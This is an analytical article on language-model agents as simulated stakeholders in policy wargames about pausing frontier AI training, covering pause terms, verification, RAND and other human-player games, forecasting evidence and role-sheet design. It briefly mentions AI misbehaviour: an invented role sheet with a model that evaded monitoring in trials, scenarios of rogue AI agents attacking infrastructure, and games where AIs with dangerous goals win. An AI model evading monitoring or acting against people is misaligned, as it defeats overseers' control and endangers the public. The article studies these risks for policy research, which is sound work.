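# Simulated stakeholder debates as wargames for AI governance policy

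## Policy wargames, language-model agents and the proposal to pause frontier training

A policy wargame is a structured exercise in which players take assigned roles, make decisions about a policy problem and face the consequences. The problem can be a war, but it can also be a political crisis, a flood or a malfunctioning robot. The technique goes back to Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reiswitz and his son devised a game of tactical manoeuvres called *Kriegsspiel*. The armed forces of most nations adopted it over the next two centuries, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations also use it.

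Since about 2023, researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players in policy wargames. They instruct each model to speak and decide as a particular stakeholder, such as an AI company, a safety researcher, a minister or an economist. These simulated stakeholders can debate a measure long before any government has to decide on it. One much-disputed measure in AI governance is a training pause, which would halt, by agreement or by law, the training of AI models above a stated size or capability. Most proposals for a pause target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

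### Kinds of wargame

In 1966 Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College separated wargames that give commanders experience of making decisions from those that give them information for making decisions, and he advised designers to aim at one or the other. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the same advice in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). A teaching game succeeds if its players make better decisions afterwards, and an analytical game succeeds if somebody learns something about the problem. In *Tom Mouat Wargaming lecture*, Mouat (2025) also separates structured problems from unstructured ones, for which he recommends what he calls discovery games. A pause on frontier training is an unstructured problem because its supporters do not agree on its terms.

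Nobody gains experience from playing a fully automated wargame, so its value has to come from analysis. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, concede that the main benefit of human players is what they learn, and that an exercise without them is strictly speaking a simulated wargame. The advantage of automation is that a computer can play the same game a hundred times and show the spread of outcomes.

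When automating a game, the form of the moves matters more than the game's purpose. In some games, each player picks moves from a fixed list, and rules determine the results. In open-ended games, players can do anything possible in real life. They describe their actions in words, and a moderator adjudicates, or decides what happens next. RAND, the US research institute, had both kinds in the 1950s, when its mathematicians and its social scientists built rival versions of a Cold War game.

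Most tabletop exercises, also known as seminar games, are open-ended. A small group of experts discusses a situation, makes decisions and deals with the consequences. Matrix games are stricter: a player proposes an action and gives several specific reasons why it would succeed, the others object, and an umpire rules. A policy debate resembles both formats but is not automatically a wargame. NATO's wargaming handbook requires friction and feedback as well as decisions, and Rex Brynen of McGill University, whom the Ministry of Defence quotes, excludes structured discussions in which no move causes anything and no time passes. By that standard, ten agents who exchange speeches about a pause and then vote are holding a discussion. The exercise becomes a wargame once one player's decision changes the situation the others face. For instance, if a company secretly continues a training run and an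 inspectorate finds it four months later, the next round opens with that discovery.

### How a language model plays a role

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given, called the prompt. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. A language-model agent combines such a model with ordinary software that calls it repeatedly, stores its output and treats that output as an action, such as a message, a vote or a move in a game.

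A language-model agent gets its role from its prompt. In Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, a player's prompt consists of a description of the persona, the history of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" For a debate on a pause, the persona description would be a role sheet setting out a simulated stakeholder's aims, powers, information and limits. For example, a national AI regulator might be able to license training runs at home but not inspect chips abroad, and might answer to a minister who wants growth. The software adds the earlier speeches and the question, the model writes a reply, and the software appends it to the history before prompting the next agent. A designer can keep secrets in the game by giving different agents different histories. The model uses patterns in its training text to fill in whatever the role sheet omits.

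Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas affect the outcome of a game about an invented conflict between two Central Asian countries, not about AI policy. They ran the game 20 times for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run when both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, in 4 runs when one leader put national aims above peace, and in 14 when both did. With so few runs, the difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, though the jump to 14 is unlikely to be. Because the personas all but determined the result, the test is good evidence that agents follow their instructions, but it provides no evidence that a real president would behave like either persona. Hogan and Brennen also advise against placing much credence in the raw probabilities.

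Programmers could automate games with fixed moves long before large language models existed. Game theory handles the simplest ones, and in the 1980s the RAND Strategy Assessment System used rule-based programs as players in simulations of large-scale conflicts. Its builders expected to spend most of 1984 on fewer than half a dozen models of how leaders escalate, partly because they had to work from unstructured prose. In an open-ended game, a program also has to interpret a situation that nobody foresaw, reason about it and answer in prose, with no examples from that game to learn from. Hogan and Brennen say this problem was intractable until large language models appeared. Designers now put the prose description straight into the prompt. This saves a great deal of labour, but the builders of the older systems had to write down each assumption about how a leader behaves, where critics could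 find it.

### What a pause proposal has to fix

The best-known demand for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published on 22 March 2023. It has since drawn more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree quickly. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, which it did not specify. It added that research in general and products already on the market could continue.

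Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the exchange, sorts the positions into five:

- a simple pause of six months or somewhat longer
- a surgical pause, which the leading developers save for the moment just before dangerous systems arrive
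- a regulatory pause, which lasts until an agency on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration can vet new models
- a total stop
- no pause

Many participants had signed the open letter, but the organisers could not find one who would defend a six-month pause. David Manheim, who had argued for a moratorium, wrote afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents were against something other than what the supporters had in mind.

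Leaving "pause" undefined also confuses the arguments, because the strength of an objection depends on the kind of pause proposed. One objection is "compute overhang", the worry that chips keep improving during a halt, so that developers leap ahead all at once when it ends. This is a serious objection to six months without training, but a much weaker one to a treaty that also controls chips. Similarly, the objection that China would catch up applies to a halt by American companies alone and has far less force against one that China has joined. A panel of simulated stakeholders given the motion "AI labs should pause" can raise both objections fluently and then vote, but the tally would be worthless because each agent may have a different measure in mind.

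A motion worth debating therefore fixes at least five terms: what triggers the pause, which training runs it covers, how long it lasts, how outsiders verify it and what ends it. The letter and the surgical pause differ greatly on these terms, and the most detailed text available, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), differs from both. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop development of AI far beyond human ability until it can proceed safely. They measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes.

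| Term | Open letter (Future of Life Institute) | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Surgical pause (Astral Codex Ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None: start at once | A treaty led by the US and China | A judgement that dangerous AI is close |
| Runs covered | Anything "more powerful than GPT-4" | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ | The leading developers' frontier runs |
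| Length | At least six months | Potentially decades | Just under the lead over the nearest rival |
| Verification | "Public and verifiable", method open | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, inspectors on site | Optional: one leading lab could stop alone |
| End | Expiry of the period | Adequate safeguards against the risks | The rival's approach |

Triggers for a pause can also be conditional. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which the pause begins when AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. Anyone simulating this treaty has to decide who plays the institutes and what evidence they receive.

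The word "pause" is least accurate as a description of what the draft treaty covers. The treaty's ceiling is below models that already exist: Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict some research as well, which Scher (2026) covers separately in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

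How long a pause can last depends on how well outsiders can check it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through what leaks from the leader. This leakage shrinks as the gap closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead longer than the size of its lead suggests. Cooperation holds as long as the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout does not exceed what either country gains from the deal. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the same mechanism would make any long pause that does not restrict chip production harder to sustain.

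*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight verification proposals. In their summary of the paper, Koopmanschap and Barten judge a pause enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip), though active concealment may raise that threshold. The draft treaty would forbid clusters of more than 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. A rule can be stricter than what inspectors are sure to detect, but a debate that treats verification as all-or-nothing ignores the clusters between these two limits, which would be banned but might escape detection.

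How a pause would end has received the least thought. Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole agreement. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on training, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to whether the danger has passed. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. He would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances and suggests four months' notice, roughly the fastest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) had warned during the EA Forum debate that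 a pause might never end. A commentator at the National University of Singapore asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, "a pause toward what, exactly?" after the company made its own call for a pause.

### Plausible, useful or predictive

Suppose a run of the simulation, meaning one complete play, ends with the AI companies accepting a monitored 18-month pause. The researchers could claim that the exchange looks realistic, that it produced useful arguments, or that real companies would also accept the pause, but they would need separate evidence for each claim.

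A simulated debate has face validity if it seems realistic, which a researcher can test by showing transcripts to people who have held the roles in question. This is the easiest test to pass, because language models train on text that people wrote and can imitate a company spokesman convincingly almost by default. A reader's judgment that the transcript is realistic is therefore little evidence about the company itself.

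Argument surfacing means using the debate to collect reasons and objections for people to examine, without claiming to predict how anyone will behave. It works if the simulation produces sound points that competent people missed when they drew up their own list. The Ministry of Defence describes a good example with human players, a five-month game of a war between Germany and France that Major General Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had planned to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Staff officers could check this finding by counting ships, and it would have been useful even if no war had come.

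Predictive validity is the hardest of these claims to establish, because the outputs must match what later happened or what real people did. The Ministry of Defence rejects this claim for wargames in general. It holds that a game can illustrate that an outcome is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, and that people can easily draw false lessons from a single run. More games with different players and scenarios allow firmer conclusions. A hundred runs of one language model only partly follow that advice, because chance varies the runs but the model stays the same. The ministry's handbook also describes games whose results matched later events, including Grierson's, but people picked out these successes afterwards, with no count of the games whose results were misleading.

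Language models also create a problem called leakage, in which a model appears to predict an event that was already in its training text. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that no lab paused in response to the 2023 letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. If simulated labs reject the letter today, they may be reproducing press coverage of that refusal. A fair test of prediction needs a decision that real actors made after the model's training text ends, and a forecast that the researchers put on record before that decision.

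## What games with human players have shown about AI policy

People played governments and AI companies in games about AI before language models could take those roles. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on about 30 sessions with 3 to 70 players each. The sessions developed into a game called Intelligence Rising. RAND and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, have since built other games. A simulated debate on a training pause would imitate or replace these exercises.

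### Racing and bargaining in Intelligence Rising

In the early sessions, players chose a role, such as a president, the head of a technology company or a campaigner, and could attempt anything that person might. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated, took private and public actions, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not timid, so they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

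The facilitator decided the consequences of each action, sometimes using a random number generator. In one game, three players acting as the presidents of the US, China and the EU reached the year 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income and press reports that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The facilitator supplied the unemployment figure, so its precision is meaningless. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. To partly address this, they ended each game with a debrief in which players could record where they disagreed with a ruling.

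They then wrote a tighter version for eight players, with two each playing the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited stock of AI talent to assign to research or products, openly or in secret. The designers made talent scarce because they wanted competition. Players roll one die for each unit of talent they commit, and a success can unlock the next item on a technology tree. A counter called "world chaos" rises as AI causes trouble.

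Facilitators later pooled their observations from 43 games over four years. They found espionage and cyberattacks in most games. Governments and the public kept reacting to the previous generation of AI, unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating it. The gains from advanced AI were more often shared by several teams than captured by a single winner. Players repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and the facilitators listed cooperation among the major challenges.

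A supporter of a pause and an opponent could both cite that list. It is limited as evidence because the rules put four or more powers in something like a race before anybody moves, which partly explains why players race. The game is also meant both to explore possible futures and to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, a mixture of purposes that McHugh warned designers against. The findings are impressions gathered afterward from the facilitators, who had also ruled on the players' moves. The more informative findings are those the rules did not dictate, such as the trouble players had keeping agreements they had chosen to make.

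The designers also noticed that most players had some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but far fewer knew this about the head of an AI lab, which matters for anyone writing role sheets. The game worked better when players already knew about both AI and the institutions.

A game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* shows how much can depend on the moderator. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a contest between the US and China. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the ban, but its effect on the odds of an invasion was the moderator's theory. A different moderator could have ruled that the ban made China more willing to talk.

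### Crisis meetings at RAND

RAND's game Tsunami deals with the same rivalry. It is about national leaders who have to integrate AGI into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about how states might behave and how to design such games.

Its larger effort is Infinite Potential, a collection of short exercises that can run many times with different people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the usual version they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear a briefing on an emergency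 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what it means and recommend a response. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. Notetakers record the judgements that most shaped the discussion, the capabilities the players wished they had and the plans they wanted written in advance.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Across four runs, what players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Players could not do both, and a training pause would create the same difficulty whenever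 an inspector found an unexplained cluster of chips. A government would have to decide whether a treaty partner was cheating or a company had hidden the cluster from everyone.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to the choice between racing and slowing down. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a US company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for support. In six runs, players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended hindering China or speeding up American work. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. How far players were willing to go also depended on whether they thought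 the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead.

A pause debate could use that finding directly. A minister's role sheet should include what the minister believes about a first-mover advantage, since so much follows from that belief. The finding doesn't show how many real officials hold either view, because RAND invited its players rather than sampling officials.

RAND's report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, in five scenarios that range from a surprise in cyberspace to energy politics on the Korean peninsula. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also draws on 26 games. The two reports share a scenario, so adding their totals could count some games twice. Players in the economic games found no easy answer to how fast the US should adopt AI. They thought that adopting it faster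 to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the US economically and geopolitically.

These reports are most reliable as records of what well-informed people thought to ask. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The reports' recommendations deserve more caution, because people who meet to say what the government lacks will usually list something. Smith and colleagues set out to learn which capabilities and plans players would want, and the players asked for faster analysis of AI systems, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan.

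### Two games with a pause in them

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises come closer to a debate among stakeholders. The players represent governments, AI labs, the safety community and the AIs themselves. Whoever plays the AIs draws the AIs' goals from a set that includes benign, dangerous and mixed ones.

One player has described two of these exercises, without disclosing which role they held. The earlier one followed a scenario similar to "Plan A", in which the US executive branch is more alarmed about AI and more competent than the players expect the real one to be. The US led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and in the player's words "the humans won easily". In the later game, "Optimal China", China was the alarmed and competent country, and its leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The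 AIs won that game easily.

The player's explanation is based on what each country could do if talks failed. The US could keep developing AI and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. That made almost any American offer attractive to China, provided it left China a share of the future. China could not make a comparable threat because it had less computing power and fewer friends, and the American government did not fear its own AI and so saw little reason to stop. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support a Chinese counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the US.

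The argument is good, but it would be just as good if nobody had played the game. The evidence from play is two games, each played once and both described by the same player. They differed in more than which country proposed the pause. The AIs' goals depended partly on luck, and "Optimal China" began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Another participant thought China had been too cautious and wanted to see it push for a deal much earlier. In Plan A, the scenario included a US government that wants to stop, which is the hardest thing to get in reality.

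With language-model agents as players, a designer could keep every role sheet the same, change only which government proposes the pause, and run each version a hundred times. Comparing the results would show whether it matters to the agents who proposes the pause. This is a narrower question than whether it matters to the US and Chinese governments, but two evenings with human players cannot answer even that.

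The second game also revealed an effect that an analyst might have missed. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, then became more important, because each month of its production was larger relative to the computing power that remained. The same reasoning applies to a pause that shuts down existing clusters but leaves chip factories running. This point, like the one about shipping delays in Grierson's game, holds whatever one thinks of the game that produced it.

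### What people add, and what they cost

People who have held government jobs know things that no document records. In every run of Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the US could order a wide shutdown of connected machines. When they had to choose which infrastructure to disconnect first, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors because they had nothing more specific. Someone without government experience might write a role sheet that gives the president the power to order a shutdown, and the simulated president would use it.

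Human players also have something at stake. A serving official may one day face a similar crisis, and colleagues at the table will remember a foolish answer. These stakes are limited, since nobody in a game loses an election or a war. RAND asks its players to represent the interests of a post, but does not require them to imitate any current or former office-holder.

Games with human players can also be designed to give officials practice with AI risks, a benefit lost when the game is fully automated. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions designed for this purpose in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet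 on defence and strategy, calls it a "category error" to describe games between language models as wargames, because wargaming is a method for studying how humans think under strategic conditions. This is a strong objection to using model-only games to learn how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis, the case the article discusses. It is a weaker objection to using them to surface arguments, because a sound objection to a treaty clause is useful whether a person or a model wrote it.

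The main burden of using human players is the time they must give. By Girven's count, RAND's first 52 runs took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 hours per run, excluding staff time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now refers to "hundreds" of simulations, so the effort is possible for a large institute with philanthropic money. But the runs are spread over many scenarios, so only a few address any one question. The four Robot Insurgency runs were not strict repetitions, because the team adjusted the scenario and the options as it went along.

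Recruiting players is harder still. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, added people who had shown an interest in AI, and followed up recommendations from invitees and its own experts. People who accept an invitation to a game about rogue AI probably take the idea more seriously than colleagues who decline. Only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former members of the US government; the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The seven games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* included law students among the members of the Principals Committee. Some of the human games that simulated debates would replace are therefore themselves simulations of officials by other people, and critics of automated debates should compare them with these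 games rather than with debates among real cabinet secretaries.

### Whether role play predicts real decisions

Avin and colleagues collected conditions under which role play suits a problem: the outcome depends on several parties' interacting decisions, nobody has a full list of the options, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the parties are in conflict. A training pause meets all of these conditions, so a game about one is worth playing, but the game's outcome is not a forecast.

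The best evidence on forecasting comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who tested role play on real conflicts unrelated to AI, including a nurses' pay claim, a contested company takeover and a quarrel between countries over river water. Participants read a short description of a conflict and a list of decisions the parties might have reached. Some chose the decision they thought most likely, which the researchers call unaided judgement. Others took the roles of the parties, met and argued until they reached a decision, and the researchers treated each group's decision as one forecast. They could then compare every forecast with what had happened.

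Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) compared forecasting methods on six conflicts. Unaided judgement was right 28 per cent of the time, experts in game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) 37 per cent, and role play 64 per cent. Role play also took far more work, with 933 participants producing only 158 forecasts, about six people for each. Green and Armstrong's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) compared unaided forecasts by experts and novices on eight conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

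In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether experts would predict decisions better if they first thought through how each party saw the conflict. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to do this before making their predictions. Across nine conflicts, the naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 33 per cent, against 28 per cent for chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. Avin and colleagues give the likely reason: one person, however expert, cannot work out alone how several parties with different goals will react to one another.

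This is impressive, but there are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The hundreds of forecasts concern only nine conflicts, and if those nine happen to suit role play, adding players will not correct the error. The researchers promoted the method they were testing, and whoever writes up a past dispute knows how it ended, so the description may unintentionally steer players towards the true outcome. A short list of possible decisions also makes the task easier than real forecasting, where the eventual decision may not be on anybody's list. Even at 60 per cent accuracy, four forecasts in ten are wrong. A pause negotiated over years by dozens of governments and companies is also very different from a pay dispute that a few students can act out in an hour.

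Even with these discounts, the results weaken the case for expert players. Tacit knowledge may be essential for spotting that a shutdown order would not work, but in these experiments students who interacted with one another made better predictions than experts who only thought about the situation. That is encouraging for simulated stakeholders, but it depends on how the simulation is run. A single model asked how an AI company would respond to a pause is doing something close to role thinking, the method that barely beat chance. Several agents who negotiate are closer to the role play that worked, but only if they respond to one another roughly as people would, which Green and Armstrong's experiments did not test because all the players were human.

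## How simulated stakeholders are built

When the students in Green and Armstrong's experiments acted out a pay dispute, they could draw on years of arguing with parents, landlords and employers. A language-model agent has no such experience, so its behavior depends heavily on its role sheet. A vague sheet leaves the model to fill in most of the character, while an overly strict one can determine the debate's outcome in advance.

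### What goes into a role sheet

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, offers a layout for character sheets that other designers could adapt. The system, ADEPT, staged two debates, each with six agents, on how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Each agent's sheet listed a guiding principle, the theories or documents behind it, typical questions, criteria for deciding, a style of argument and "forbidden moves", meaning actions or lines of reasoning that the character would avoid or oppose.

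ADEPT's layout is enough for a debate about what is right. But a dispute over a training pause is also a negotiation, and the layout has no field for how the parties can help or hurt one another. A sheet for a pause debate needs to list the actor's aims, legal powers and private information, as well as what the actor will trade, what it will refuse, and what it will do if the talks fail.

Each agent's aims need an order of priority to determine which it gives up when they conflict. Without one, an agent told to value both safety and growth can praise both in every speech. Role sheets also need to limit each actor's powers, especially what it can do without someone else's consent. For example, any AI company can delay its own training, but competitors who agree to slow down together might break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according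 to the Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. If the role sheets omit this legal problem, the simulated companies can sign a pact in the first round that real lawyers might have stopped.

Private information, even something as simple as the date of a company's next training run, gives the other players a reason to ask questions and demand inspections.

Refusals are the riskiest field on a stakeholder's sheet, because they can decide the outcome. Zohny's Catholic bioethicist, whose sheet drew on the sanctity of life, opposed both options that would take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, a position the designer had more or less written in. The intensive-care nurse is more interesting, because the same sheet produced different votes in the two debates. Before a debate, a designer can list the votes that follow directly from the sheets and count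 only the others as findings.

An actor's plan for what it will do if talks fail determines how hard it can bargain, as the player in the AI Futures Project's two games found when comparing American and Chinese offers. The plan should name an action and a date, so that failing to reach a deal changes the next round.

The sheets below are for a motion that the US and China halt training runs above a stated size for 18 months, with inspectors in large data centres. All the details are invented.

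| Field | Safety researcher | Frontier AI company | Policymaker | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Head of testing at an independent institute | Chief executive of one of the three leading developers | Chair of a US Senate committee | Adviser to the US Treasury |
| Aims, in order | Time to learn whether developers can control the next models; access to those models | Stay within three months of the lead; avoid a disaster; grow revenue | Prevent a disaster; keep the US ahead of China; win re-election | Benefits that exceed costs; open competition |
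| Powers | Can publish and testify; cannot stop a training run | Can delay its own runs, lobby and sue; cannot bind rivals | Can hold hearings and draft bills; cannot pass a law or sign a treaty alone | Can publish estimates; has no vote |
| Private information | A model evaded monitoring in 3 of 200 unpublished trials | The next big run starts in six weeks | A low-confidence briefing puts China nine months behind | A draft estimate of lost investment runs from 15 to 40 per cent |
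| Will trade | A shorter pause for permanent access | A delay, if the same rule binds its rivals | Limits on state laws for stronger federal testing | Support for a pause, if it has a review date |
| Will refuse | A pause that nobody can verify | A halt that binds it alone; handing over its models | A treaty without inspections in China | A single cost figure without a range |
| If talks fail | Publishes the trials within a week | Starts the run on schedule | Introduces a bill on testing alone | Recommends making developers liable for harm |

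The economist cannot force anyone to do anything and can affect the outcome only by changing other players' minds. If the agents ignore one another's arguments, the economist has no influence.

### Archetypes and the record of 2026

All four of these sheets are archetypes, written from a general idea of the group. A record-grounded role starts from dated documents of what a real actor said and did. Archetypes are quick to write and do not attribute invented words to a real person, but they bring the writer's stereotypes into the game, and the model adds its own.

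If a designer had written at the start of 2026 that AI companies oppose a pause, the simulated company would have missed the most important offer, which was to slow down if its competitors had to as well. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape its language. The signatories argued that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

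In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued for slower capability gains so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his view that each company had the responsibility and incentive to slow its own work when safety required it. Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months without asking competitors to do the same, so its objection was only to slowing down by agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, went further. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports his view that safety is an engineering matter and that this reduces the need for new regulation or a slowdown.

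The positions changed again on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Yet Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, of its next model until at least January. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, meanwhile told the Financial Times that being at the frontier was "priority zero", according to Mathur's (2026) summary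 of the interview in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

A designer could therefore find a dated document to support either "Anthropic supports a pause" or "Anthropic opposes a pause". Recording Anthropic's position on each term of the motion, instead of a single label, avoids this problem. By December 2026 Anthropic had accepted a delay of at least six weeks to its own run. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted a law requiring developers to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and perhaps to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. A simulated Anthropic given these positions would probably reject an open-ended halt but negotiate over a conditional one.

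Whoever builds the roles also needs to sort the documents by speaker. Employees signed the July petition, but their signatures do not commit their employers. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis among those who agreed with Amodei in September, but Kavukcuoglu had replaced him as head of Google DeepMind in August. A role built from Hassabis's endorsement could give the company a view that its current head has not expressed.

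A company's actions usually deserve more weight than its statements because delays cost money, but the actions also need close reading. UA.News points out that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had also listed its shares on the stock exchange eleven days before the announcement. Karpf (2026) had already objected in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei wanted to manage the pace of a race his own company was winning. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slower progress might benefit the leading developers financially, since each generation of models costs more than the last. A good sheet includes the company's commercial interest next to its stated reasons and does not tell the agent which is the real motive.

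Even when a role is based on an actor's public record, the designer has to invent parts of it, because public documents seldom reveal the actor's private information or its real limit in a negotiation. Large companies leave a long record, but a small developer or a foreign ministry may leave almost none. Documents written after a decision can also reveal that decision to the simulated actor. An archetype is good enough for surfacing arguments, but a claim about what Meta would do needs Meta's record. Whether the record helps enough is a question to test against later events.

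### Divisions inside each group

Safety researchers also disagree with one another. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, said Coxon was right and put his own estimate of that risk above 10 per cent within ten years. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the July petition and compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". The researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a halt that could last decades. All of them fear losing control of AI, but they differ on whether a frontier company is a good place to work on the problem and on how much slowing is enough. A designer who includes only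 one safety seat has to choose one of these views or blend them into a position that none of these people holds.

Policymakers range from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, to President Trump, who has been sceptical of calls to slow down.

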